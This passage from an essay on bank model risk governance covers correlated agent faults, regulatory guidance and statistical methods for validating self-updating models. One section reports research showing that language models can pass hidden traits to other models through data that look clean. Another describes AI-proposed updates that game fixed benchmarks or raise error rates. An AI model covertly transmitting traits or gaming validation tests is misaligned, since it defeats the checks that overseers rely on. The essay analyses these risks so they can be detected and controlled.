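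With many agents, the separate faults average out to 0.15, but the shared fault does not average out at all. In the worst 5 percent of cases, it is present three-fifths of the time, so the average harm per agent in those cases is

(0.03 ÷ 0.05) × 1 + 0.15 = 0.75

With the shared fault, the figure stays near 0.75 however many agents the bank adds, whereas it would otherwise approach 0.15. Validators could pass every agent in its own review, with an accurate estimate of 0.18, and still miss the main danger.

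Faults can also spread from agent to agent. Nagaraj and Lee show that an outbreak stays small if each compromised agent passes the fault to fewer than one other on average. If the average is above one, the fault can reach a large part of the group, and at an average of two it can reach about 80 percent. Dividing the agents into 16 isolated segments limits the spread to about 5 percent of the group, as long as the fault starts in only one segment.

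Using a different underlying model for each agent may not be enough either. Nagaraj and Lee describe agents with nothing in common except that they copy one another more under stress. In their example, this raises average harm in the worst 5 percent of cases to 0.29, compared with an expected 0.17. The monograph assumes that real agents behave this way, and all its parameters are illustrative.

Aldridge and Krawciw extend the concern to different firms training similar systems on the same public data. In their simulation, the chance of two such systems losing money together rises from 39.2 percent in calm markets to 79.3 percent under stress. These figures should not count as evidence, because Aldridge and Krawciw chose the simulation's parameters to produce them. Their historical example is more persuasive. In August 2007, one or more large quantitative funds had to sell shares quickly,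 and the falling prices caused losses at many separately managed funds with similar portfolios. People designed those strategies, so the problem is older than automated model-making, but automation could make it more common by leading more firms to the same underlying models.

### Traits that pass through clean-looking data

Models can also share a fault because one of them produced the other's training data. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a trait can pass from one language model to another through data that show no sign of it, and called this subliminal learning. Their basic experiment, as Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe it, goes like this:

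1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, then ask it to continue short lists of random numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
3. They train a "student", which starts from the same base model but never receives the instruction, on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often says the owl.

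*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues' filter removed between 23 and 38 percent of the answers, and that each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but only for some animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

One proposed explanation relies on the teacher and student starting with identical weights. The teacher's preference for owls slightly changes which numbers it tends to produce. Training the student to produce the same numbers shifts its weights slightly toward the teacher's, so it picks up some of the teacher's other traits. This would also explain why a shared base model matters so much.

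Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much it matters whether teacher and student are the same model, using small models whose history they knew. When they were the same, 97 percent of training runs raised the student's preference for the target animal above that of every comparison student, and the median rise in those runs was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had the same design but started from different random weights and read their original training data in a different order, 19 percent of runs did so, with a median rise of 0.8 points. Transfer between different models is therefore possible but usually tiny. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student, which named cats 2.0 percent of the time before training and 1.2 percent after.

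Researchers have disagreed about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with LoRA, a cheaper and very common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. It disappeared when training adjusted all of the student's weights. Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison after tuning the learning rate, the size of each training step, for every set-up. With 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for one with all its weights adjusted. Full training also began to transfer the preference when they supplied far more data. Tang and colleagues saw transfer under full training too. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) did as well, using a stronger way of giving the teacher its trait, so the effect doesn't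 depend on LoRA, though it is stronger with it.

Nief and colleagues' other finding has held up better. A student often shows the trait only when it has the same system prompt (its standing instructions) as in training. In one of their tests, students named the wolf in 50 percent of answers under the original prompt and 13 percent with no prompt, compared with a normal rate of 9 percent. Nief and colleagues took this as a sign of fragility, but it also means a validator who tests under the wrong prompt could miss the trait.

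Vo and colleagues studied that situation in chains of models resembling repeated retraining. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, trained a fresh copy on numbers it generated, and continued for ten generations. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer about animals, their first students in 55.6 percent, and the tenth generation in 21.1 percent. The unmodified model never mentioned them in 300 answers. When the researchers removed the system prompt, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of its internal activity still showed a shift towards the original teachers. The researchers ran only three chains, and chose two of them because the filter removed little of those teachers' output, so the rate of decline may not be typical.

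A validator who inspected the training data would have found correctly formatted numbers in all of these experiments. Feng and colleagues note that human readers and language-model judges detect at most a slight trace of the trait in such data. The data would therefore pass the usual checks for accuracy, relevance and gaps. A record of which model generated the data, and which base model it came from, would be more useful, because the validator could use it to identify when inheritance is likely. The validator could then test the student on subjects unrelated to its training. Feng and colleagues recommend including everyday requests, such as for a short story, because some students that don't name the animal when asked for a favourite still mention it elsewhere.

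This matters where one language model writes training data for another, particularly when a bank or developer repeatedly retrains copies of the same base model on their predecessors' output. It does not affect a credit scorecard that software fits to past loans. Most of the experiments used harmless preferences in small models. They show that one model can pass a trait to another in a hidden way, but provide little evidence of how often this would happen with a trait that could damage a bank's decisions.

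### Is review impossible, or organised wrongly?

Most of these arguments are against reviewing a single version once a year. A bank can respond to weekly retraining by approving limits within which a model may change, or by validating the process that produces the versions. It can respond to shared faults by reviewing all the agents that depend on one underlying model together. The critics propose similar remedies. Narayanan and Nagaraj still want people to approve the baseline for each agent's reasoning, and Aldridge and Krawciw want independent review of the objective a system pursues. Nagaraj and Lee write that the existing governance process "transfers with high fidelity" to agents, although they would replace the measurements it uses.

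Evidence that governance is failing now does not show that it has to fail. In an informal LinkedIn poll by Aldridge and Krawciw, 88 percent of finance professionals reported no working governance framework for AI agents. In regulatory filings by 100 of the largest American money managers, they found that 75 disclosed using AI, and only 24 of those disclosed a formal policy on governing it. The poll was self-selected, and a firm may have a policy it doesn't mention in a filing. Even at face value, the figures describe firms that have not tried to govern these systems, so they do not show that review cannot work.

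Banks need to control irreversible actions before they happen. Nagaraj and Lee prove that detection and reversal cannot replace prevention when an agent can cause irreversible harm, but the proof assumes that a reviewer cannot stop the action beforehand. They acknowledge that the result weakens if review can sometimes block it. A reviewer who must approve every large transfer, for example, can stop one before the money leaves. When actions are too fast or too numerous for a person to approve, the bank has to withhold the agent's permission to take them.

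Two difficulties remain after these changes. A bank cannot examine the models of competitors whose systems may fail at the same time as its own, so only a regulator or some shared arrangement could review that risk. Hidden inheritance also makes clean test results weaker evidence than they used to be, because a trait may appear only under conditions nobody thought to test. Validators have always faced that problem to some extent, but it is worse when the model came from another model, and more frequent reviews will not help if they repeat the same tests.

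## The argument that existing principles are enough

A model risk manager can accept most of those criticisms and still expect the principles of the 2011 guidance to survive. Banks would keep independent validation and effective challenge, apply them most strictly where a failure would do the most harm, and replace the methods that no longer work. On this view, the yearly review is a method, so a bank can drop it and keep the principle behind it.

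Sharma (2026), in *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI*, argued that governance, independent validation and effective challenge remained sound, although the things they apply to had changed. Krishan Sharma leads model risk work at Citigroup and was writing for GARP, an association of risk managers, two months before the regulators replaced the 2011 guidance. Sharma recommended that banks add continuous monitoring and controls on use to catch changes between reviews. Sharma also said regulators would need to define how much explanation is enough for effective challenge, which they had never done, and warned that banks were coming to depend on a few AI vendors, so one vendor's fault could affect many banks at once.

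Dependence on vendors is the hardest of these problems to fit into the argument, because a bank cannot see into its competitors' systems, and Sharma conceded that controls inside a single firm become less effective here. The article also relies on experience and reasoning, and presents no evidence that the adapted methods work.

Patrick Harker, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025, took a similar position from the supervisors' side in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026). He argued that examiners already have tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely, even though recent federal guidance stopped short of rules. An examiner can ask who is able to switch an agent off without first deciding whether the agent is a model. Regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank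 Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. State agencies, which supervise about 79 percent of American banks, have gone further. Their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners in September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

### What the April 2026 guidance covers

The fullest official version of this view is SR 26-2, the guidance that the Federal Reserve issued in April 2026 with the OCC and the FDIC. The agencies kept the principles and loosened the methods, but left out the systems to which the principles are hardest to apply.

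They defined a model as a "complex" quantitative method that draws on statistical, economic or financial theory to produce numerical estimates from data. The word "complex" is new. They excluded simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet sums, and rule-based software that doesn't use such theory. A rule that rejects anyone with a recent bankruptcy is therefore not a model. The invented bank's scorecard is still a model, even though a clerk could add up the points by hand, because the developers used statistical theory to set the points.

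The agencies expected the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also apply to a smaller bank that relies on many complex models or does business beyond ordinary community banking.

How strictly a bank applies the principles depends on each model's materiality, which combines the model's exposure (how much its output affects the bank's business) with its purpose. For an immaterial model, a bank may do little more than list it, monitor it and check whether it has become material. The bank assesses materiality the same way whether a person or a program built the model.

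Validators also have more freedom in choosing their methods and timing. When examining a model's theory is impractical, they can judge its conceptual soundness by using interpretability measures, which estimate how each input affects the output, or by comparing it with other models. This helps when nobody can explain why a program chose a design. The agencies no longer call for a yearly review or set any other fixed interval, and the timing now depends partly on how often and how much the model changes.

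Validation still generally comes before a model's first use. A bank with an urgent business need may start earlier, provided it gives closer attention to the model's limits, informs the people concerned, and restricts the model's use or monitors it more closely. For a model that software rebuilds every week, this exception could become the usual practice.

Effective challenge remains central. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies described it as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate model risk and get models changed, from development through monitoring. They need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes. In 2011 the regulators listed incentives alongside competence and influence. The definition no longer includes incentives, which now come up only in a passage on conflicts of interest, such as those between developers and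 validators.

In a footnote to SR 26-2, the agencies excluded generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images) and agentic AI from the guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI models, so it applies to a neural network that predicts defaults but not to a language model that summarises loan files. For anything the guidance doesn't cover, the agencies wrote that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls.

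The OCC also wrote in April that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management in general and banks' use of generative and agentic AI in particular. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consulting firm CRA, still described the request as planned. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

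### When an agent builds the scorecard

The footnote creates an awkward case when an agent builds a conventional credit model. If an agent produces the twelve-variable scorecard, hands it over and stops, SR 26-2 covers the scorecard because it is an ordinary statistical model, but doesn't cover the agent that chose the data and wrote the code.

Even so, validating the scorecard also tests much of the agent's work. Under SR 26-2, validators assess the key modelling choices, the assumptions, the qualitative judgements and the selection of data, and here the agent was responsible for all of them. Suppose it started with 80,000 accounts and dropped the 6,000 that customers had opened by post, because those records were in an older format. That is data selection, so the validator should retrieve those accounts and score them. If the scorecard predicts that 3.2 percent of them, or 192, will go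 bad, and 300 actually did, the validator has found, without questioning the agent, that the scorecard underestimates the risk of these customers by more than a third.

Some risks don't show up this way. If a vendor replaces the language model underneath the agent, the existing scorecard doesn't change, so nothing prompts a new validation. Yet the next scorecard will in effect come from a different developer. Similarly, if the agent has built thirty models for the bank and tends to discard awkward records in all of them, validators who review the models one at a time may find thirty small omissions and never connect them.

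A careful bank could interpret the guidance broadly enough to cover some of this. The agencies recommend assessing model risk in aggregate, including reliance on common methods and any other factor that could affect several models at once. An agent that built thirty of them is surely such a factor. The agencies also apply the principles to vendors' products, which can be parameter values as well as complete models. On that reading, the bank would treat the agent much like a modelling firm it had hired, learning how it works and tracking the quality of what it delivers. But the agencies did not say this explicitly, and a bank that prefers a narrower reading can cite the footnote.

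The boundary is harder to find if the agent stays involved after building the model. A scorecard that an agent delivers once a year is a separate model, but an agent that adjusts the weights every night, or reads each application and moves the score up or down, may have become part of the model, and the combination could count as agentic AI. A bank might then take a scorecard out of the guidance by attaching an agent to it, even though the loans are the same and the risk has probably grown. That is hard to reconcile with matching scrutiny to consequences, because the footnote classifies systems by technology.

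### The OCC's framework for examiners

In November 2026, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), Bulletin 2026-54, partly filled the gap by introducing a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use AI. Following an executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The OCC prepared the document with the help of such a system, and a person reviewed and approved it.

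The framework has sixteen components, from data governance to internal audit, and the OCC intended it mainly for the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. Examiners should look at how AI adds to familiar risks, such as credit and compliance risk, rather than treat it as a separate category.

The argument's central idea is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure grow. A bank may classify each use by those consequences, how much agency it has given the system, and how closely people oversee the system. Technical sophistication matters less. As the OCC points out, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

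Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists factors a bank could weigh, including whether a decision is reversible, what the system has permission to do, and which other systems depend on it. The bank may classify a use before deployment and again after any material change. Human involvement can also vary. A person "in the loop" approves an output or action before it takes effect, while a person "on the loop" watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in.

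This framework handles the scorecard-building agent better than the footnote does. If the agent drafts a scorecard that developers then check line by line, people still make most of the decisions. The bank delegates far more when the same agent puts new weights into live mortgage lending overnight, and a mistake there would do more harm. An examiner using the framework would have good reason to expect stronger controls in the second case, even though the technology is the same.

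According to Morrison Foerster, the principles of model risk management may be instructive for these systems, but a bank may adjust the scope, frequency and independence of validation. The adjustment could reflect how fast the system changes, whether it gives different answers to the same input, and whether a vendor keeps updating it. A fast-changing system needs more frequent checks, but it is less clear why independence should vary with the rate of change. The OCC suggests more independent validation for high-consequence uses, but the wording leaves room for less independence elsewhere.

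Scaling controls to consequences also means relaxing them where the consequences are small. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has called for lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI, according to Campbell (2026) in *Bowman*.

Regulators elsewhere have drawn the boundary differently, and CRA describes international approaches as increasingly divergent. In Britain, the Bank of England's supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024, counts both qualitative and quantitative outputs, so a language model's written assessment of a borrower can qualify as the output of a model. Canada's banking regulator included AI and machine-learning methods in the definition of a model in its guideline E-23, which is due to take effect in May 2027. The difference matters little for a scorecard that recalibrates itself every month, because SR 26-2 covers that too. But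 when a system learns through a language-model agent, British and Canadian supervisors can start from their ordinary principles, whereas American supervisors first have to explain why principles that formally exclude the system should still guide its review.

### Testing an agent's beliefs apart from its profits

Adapting validation to agents requires methods that can locate a fault in a chain of decisions. In *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems*, Dixon (2026) proposed testing an agent's beliefs, forecasts, actions and objective separately. A validator could then distinguish an agent that misreads its situation from one that reads it correctly but acts badly.

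The method borrows from the mathematics of acting without full information. An investor cannot observe directly whether the economy has entered a recession, and can only hold a probability that it has. The agent's belief at time t is a set of such probabilities, one for each possible state s of the world:

bₜ(s) = the probability that the world is in state s, given everything observed up to time t

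Dixon tried the approach on an agent that manages a portfolio of seven large American shares, a gold fund and a Treasury bond fund. About once a month, the agent goes through these steps:

1. A language model receives market and economic data, along with its previous beliefs, and returns probabilities for five states: AI boom, soft landing, inflation shock, recession and crisis. Nobody asks it for trades at this stage.
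2. A formula combines the probabilities with market data to forecast each asset's return.
3. An optimiser turns the forecasts into a portfolio, with no more than 35 percent in any one asset.

The agent did well judged by results alone. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.68, compared with 1.26 for an equal split among the nine assets and 0.95 for a standard mix of 60 percent shares and 40 percent bonds. Its worst fall from a peak was 7.8 percent, compared with 11.8 percent for the equal split. The equal split grew faster, at 23.1 percent a year compared with the agent's 15.9 percent, but with much larger swings.

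The agent's beliefs were much worse. This table compares the average probability the agent gave each state with how often that state occurred, according to labels Dixon assigned afterwards.

| State | Agent's average probability | Share of periods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI boom | 7.4% | 27.8% |
| Soft landing | 7.5% | 22.2% |
| Inflation shock | 16.5% | 16.7% |
| Recession | 13.6% | 0% |
| Crisis | 55.0% | 33.3% |

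The agent put the probability of a crisis above 50% on average and largely missed the good periods. A validator who saw only the Sharpe ratio would have had no reason to suspect this. The bias may even have raised the ratio by keeping the portfolio cautious. If so, the same fault could look like skill in one market and be costly in another.

Testing the objective matters too. Dixon scored each strategy by its average yearly return minus 3.5 times its variance, where 3.5 expresses how much the investor dislikes risk:

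Agent: 18.4% − 3.5 × 1.19% = 14.2%

Equal split: 22.1% − 3.5 × 3.08% = 11.3%

The agent beats the equal split only because the figure is 3.5. With the same two portfolios and any figure below about 2, the equal split would come out ahead. Someone at the bank has to defend the choice of 3.5, since testing the agent can't show whether that number is right.

The experiment is weak evidence. It covers only 18 decisions, so few that a standard test could not reject the agent's estimate for crisis at the usual 5 percent level, despite a gap of nearly 22 percentage points. The labels come from the returns that followed each decision, which are only a proxy for the true state of the economy. Dixon acknowledges both limits. Two years of data with a one-year lookback also leave room for only about 12 monthly decisions, and the paper does not explain the rest. One benchmark, which is supposed to balance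 the risk of each asset, has exactly the same results as the equal split on every measure, so it may not have worked as intended. Adding the language model's beliefs to market data raised the Sharpe ratio from 1.60 to 1.68, which could easily be luck over so short a period. The forecasts were also never tested directly against later returns, as Dixon had proposed.

The idea is better than the experiment, but it depends on how the bank builds the agent. This agent had to write down its probabilities before anything else happened, which gave the validator something to check. An agent that cleans data, tries designs and writes a report in one long run produces no such record unless somebody designs it to. A bank that wants to validate agents this way would therefore have to require from the start that they record their probabilities as a separate first step.

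### Whether a bank can fail a flexible standard

If banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of validation, it is hard to say what counts as inadequate validation. Suppose two banks retrain the same kind of scorecard every week. One validates every thirteenth version and the other once a year. Each can claim it adapted its validation to the rate of change, and an examiner could not show from the text of SR 26-2 that either is wrong.

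*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, makes a related objection. It accepts that the 2011 guidance fitted language models badly and that applying it rigidly was slowing careful deployment, but argues that regulators should not have withdrawn it without a replacement. The old guidance gave each model a named owner and an independent validator, whereas SR 26-2 does not specify who is responsible for a mistake that several agents pass along.

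The agencies strengthened the objection by making SR 26-2 non-binding. They wrote that it contains no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. The November framework is also non-binding, so an examiner cannot fault a bank simply for departing from either document.

Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, replies that generative and agentic AI are changing too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, but that banks still have to address the risks. That obligation comes from the law underlying the guidance. In another footnote to SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies reserved the right to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. Under its own rules on guidance, the OCC criticizes specific practices that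 could harm a bank's safety or its customers, and examiners may cite guidance as an example of sound conduct. So a bank that let an agent change mortgage scores with nobody monitoring the results could still face supervisory action. But the examiner would have to show that the practice was dangerous, which is harder than showing that the bank had skipped a required step.

How much protection this gives depends on how readily examiners can criticise banks, which is changing. The OCC and FDIC have issued a final rule on unsafe or unsound practices and on the formal notices that tell a bank to fix a problem. The head of the OCC called the changes a return to risk-based supervision, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that in October the top Democrat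 on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks. The federal agencies have excluded agentic AI, and state attorneys general have pressed Congress to do the opposite, according to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

The 2011 guidance was never very precise either. Apart from the yearly review, it contained few requirements that any two examiners would have applied in the same way. Banks made it testable by writing their own policies, and they can do the same for models that change every week. A bank might decide in advance that its scorecard goes back to the validators if any weight changes by more than 10 percent, if its ability to rank borrowers falls by a set amount, or after 13 versions regardless. Internal audit can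 then check whether the bank followed its policy.

That answers the objection that a bank cannot fail its own test, but the bank still sets the thresholds, so a lenient bank would pass. An examiner who sees the thresholds at a dozen banks can more easily notice which bank is lenient. This requires banks to put their thresholds in writing and examiners to be willing to tell a bank that its thresholds are too loose.

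## The argument for validating the updating process

A bank that decides in advance when its scorecard must be revalidated already has rules for updates as well as for individual versions. Some statisticians and regulators would go further and have validators approve the procedure for creating, testing and accepting new versions, along with limits on what may change. A version within those limits would go live without a full review. The bank whose software produced 2,080 versions of 40 models a year would then have 40 updating procedures to review, which ten validators could manage.

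This only works if the automatic test inside the procedure stays reliable however often the software uses it. The usual tests do not.

### How bad approvals accumulate

Suppose a bad update has a 5 percent chance of passing the bank's test. That is a respectable standard for a single update. If the software proposes 50 bad updates and each result is independent, the chance that at least one passes is

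1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

If a test lets through 5 percent of bad updates, the chance that at least one gets through exceeds one half after 14 bad updates. If the test lets through 0.5 percent, that takes 139 bad updates. Only bad updates add to this risk, so if one update in ten is bad, the chance over 50 updates is about 23 percent with the 5 percent test. But a bank producing 2,080 versions a year at that rate would have 208 bad ones, and should expect the same test to let through about ten of them.

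Automated search makes bad updates more likely. Any change that makes an agent say yes more often tends to raise both its correct and its mistaken approvals, so software that measures only the correct ones will keep changes that also increase the mistakes. (Analysts of trading strategies face a related problem, and correct their results for the number of strategies tried.)

Testing every version on the same stored cases can also let through a version that does well only on those cases. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, describe an extreme case in which a new version copies a trusted method on every stored case and returns yes for everything else. It would match the trusted method's benchmark score exactly, but get every new case wrong where the right answer is no. More realistically, a developer adjusts a threshold until a version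 just passes, and that version passes partly by luck on the stored cases.

Validating an agent's tools separately is not enough either. Sun and colleagues give an example of two statistical tests that each have a false positive rate of about 5 percent. An agent that runs the second test whenever the first is negative has a false positive rate of 5.87 percent. A single update can raise an agent's error rate far more. They cite an agent with a target error rate of 10 percent whose actual rate on one benchmark rose from 8.2 to 78 percent when its developers replaced Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Claude Haiku 3.5.

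### Continual validation

Sun and colleagues, statisticians at Purdue University, propose a method they call continual validation for agents that analyse data and reach a yes-or-no decision. A false positive, or Type I error, is a yes when the right answer is no. At the invented bank, an agent might decide whether to offer the credit card to a new group of applicants, and the right answer would be no if more than 5 percent of the group would default.

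The bank first chooses two numbers. The highest acceptable false-positive rate for any decision is α, here 5 percent. The lifetime risk, δ, is the acceptable chance of *ever* admitting a version that breaks the limit, here 0.5 percent. To leave room for that risk, each version has to meet a slightly stricter limit:

α′ = (α − δ) ÷ (1 − δ) = 0.045 ÷ 0.995 = 4.52%

The bank also needs a reference analysis, which is a standard method with a known ceiling on its false-positive rate, and a set of simulated scenarios in which the right answer is no. Each update then goes through these steps:

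1. The validator freezes the new version, including its language model, prompts, tools, code and thresholds.
2. If the version uses a kind of information that no scenario varies, the validator adds scenarios that do.
3. Software simulates fresh data from every scenario, and runs the new version and the reference analysis on the same data.
4. For each scenario, the software counts the false positives and calculates an upper bound on the version's true rate.
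5. The bound gets more cautious with every attempt. For update number r, the chance that the bound is too low is at most δᵣ = 6(δ − δ₀) ÷ (π²r²). Here δ₀ is a reserve, 0.1 percent in this example, for errors in the ceiling on the reference analysis.
6. The version goes live only if its bound is no higher than α′ in every scenario. Otherwise the current version stays in use.

The shrinking share in step 5 is an error budget. The first update may use 0.24 percent of risk, the second 0.06 percent and the tenth 0.0024 percent. A rejected update also uses up its share, because otherwise a developer could keep resubmitting bad versions with the same chance of approval each time.

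Sun and colleagues prove that the chance of ever admitting a version that exceeds α′ in any scenario of its test is at most δ. This holds for any number of updates, even if the proposer is trying to get a bad one admitted.

The proof is short. Take a bad version. The validator froze it before the test data existed, so its worst scenario is already settled, and the fresh data are a fair sample of how it behaves there. It can pass only if the bound for that scenario is too low, which has a probability of at most δᵣ whatever happened earlier. The chance that this happens at least once is no greater than the sum of the separate chances. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, that sum is

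δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … = δ − δ₀

Adding the reserve brings the sum to δ. With a fixed 5 percent test, the sum would grow without limit. For a single decision, the false-positive rate is at most α′ if every admitted version is good. Including the small chance that one is not raises the bound to α′ + (1 − α′)δ, which equals α.

Later updates can still be approved, because the number of simulated studies required rises slowly. If the reference analysis has a 4 percent false-positive rate, a version that never gives a positive result where the reference gives a negative one needs 1,414 simulated studies per scenario at the first update and 4,050 at the thousandth. Without the comparison to the reference, testing a version with the same error rate would take 28,008 studies at the first update. The drawback is that a version whose true rate is only just within the limit will usually fail.

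Some updates need no new test. An agent's software may confine the language model to a few permitted procedures, each of which ends in a decision that fixed code computes. The validator can then test a rule that returns yes whenever *any* of those procedures would. The agent cannot produce more false positives than that rule, whichever procedures the language model chooses, so the bank can accept a vendor's new model without retesting. Narayanan and Nagaraj would instead suspend every high- and medium-risk agent when the vendor releases a new model. The exemption from retesting does not cover an agent that writes its own code or computes a number that affects the decision.

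### What the experiments found

Sun and colleagues tried the method on two agents. One uses a clinical study to decide whether a test drug delivers its active substance to the body in the same way as a reference product. The other decides whether a shopping app should launch a new feature after a 14-day trial. Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer and proposed one update in each of ten rounds. The researchers repeated the experiment 20 times for each way of admitting updates.

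False-positive rates reached 0.098 for the drug agent and 0.183 for the feature agent without validation, but were at most 0.045 and 0.044 with continual validation. The table compares five methods. Power is the chance of answering yes when yes is correct, and attainable power is the power a developer would reach if it knew each version's true error rate. Dashes mark combinations with no power figure in the main results.

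| Method | Drug agent: runs that broke the 5% limit | Drug agent: attainable power kept | Feature agent: runs that broke the 5% limit | Feature agent: attainable power kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No validation | 100% | – | 60% | – |
| Admit any version with proven higher power | 100% | – | 95% | – |
| Fixed benchmark | 20% | – | 0% | 98% |
| Choose from options tested once at the start | 0% | 52% | 0% | 80% |
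| Continual validation | 0% | 82% | 0% | 96% |

Requiring proof of improvement was no safer than having no check, and for the feature agent it let the false-positive rate reach 0.817. This result is a reason for caution about procedures like the one in *ImproveAnyTask*, where a candidate replaces the current model if its score on the target task rises. The fixed benchmark did slightly better than continual validation on the feature agent because it happened to cover the scenarios in which all six harmful updates would have broken the limit. On the drug agent, the harmful updates broke the limit in scenarios the benchmark didn't cover.

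In one run, the developer proposed checking the feature trial every day, which raised the false-positive rate to 0.17. After the validator rejected this, the developer wrote a new rule that allowed an early launch only on very strong evidence, and the final version had a false-positive rate of 0.043. But that version would detect only 21 percent of useful features, so an agent can keep most of the attainable statistical power and still have low power.

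The experiments are good evidence that the method can work when a developer invents new rules, but ten rounds cannot test a lifetime guarantee, which depends on the proof. The researchers tested the agents' underlying rules without running the language model on every simulated study, so it is less clear whether the method is practical for an agent that has to run in full thousands of times. Anthropic partly funded Wang's research.

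### Changes that regulators approve in advance

Medical regulators already let companies obtain approval for future changes to their devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first predetermined change control plans in 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. A manufacturer submits the plan when it applies to sell a device. If the FDA authorises both the device and the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

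FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The description of modifications lists the intended changes. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each one, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks. A plan can cover automatic updates as well as manual ones. The current version, issued in August 2025, keeps this structure and is still non-binding, although the law behind it is binding.

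Two details of the FDA's approach resemble continual validation. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), the FDA recommends that a manufacturer record, but not implement, a change that fails its acceptance criteria. And a company that seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one must use the version of the existing device from before any changes under the plan. A fixed point of comparison keeps small declines from adding up unnoticed, which is also a reason for Sun and colleagues to compare every version with the same reference analysis.

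But the FDA expects a narrower range of changes. Its *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*, still a draft in May 2026, extends these plans to devices in general. King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices* reports that under this draft a plan should contain only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. Monthly retraining of a fixed design would fit that description, but an agent that invents new decision rules would not, even though continual validation could test those rules. Sun and colleagues suggest their method as a statistical framework for these plans, but to use it this way the FDA would have to accept limits on a system's errors in place of a list of its changes.

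The FDA has not decided how to regulate generative AI in medical devices. It released a discussion paper in August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the options for controlling changes range from internal records to prior FDA authorisation. One option is a change control plan, which would have to deal with updates that an outside developer makes to the underlying model. The FDA's page on the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes it as neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Covington expects formal policy to take months or years.

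*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA also has not said what evidence an update needs when another AI system selects it, and proposes an independent clinical evaluation.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule. A provider of a high-risk system must show in a "conformity assessment" that the system meets the Act's requirements, and must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". As *Update Opacity* (2026) explains, changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. For example, a provider could specify periodic retraining within a set range, but turning a tool that supports decisions into one that makes them would require a new assessment. The rule could matter to lenders because the Act treats assessing individuals'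 creditworthiness as high-risk. It is still untested, though, because under a 2026 amendment the duties on accuracy and disclosure for high-risk systems apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* identifies a weakness in both regimes. The accuracy of one version does not establish the accuracy of the next, so an approved retraining procedure should come with a statement of how often it produces a version that fails. Neither the FDA nor the AI Act explicitly calls for one.

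In American banking, no regulator approves such a plan before use. A bank can limit how far retraining may change its scorecard, but only its own validators would approve those limits.

### Certifying where an update acted

Approving changes in advance assumes that an update changes only what its developer declared. Usama and Qadir (2026) tested that assumption on language models in *Where Did the Update Go?* and found that it usually fails.

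Their method uses a declared change envelope, which is the set of inputs on which an update may change the model's decisions. A bank might declare, for instance, that an update affects only self-employed applicants. Certification works like this:

1. Before training, the developer writes a rule that identifies the inputs in the envelope and publishes its hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the rule.
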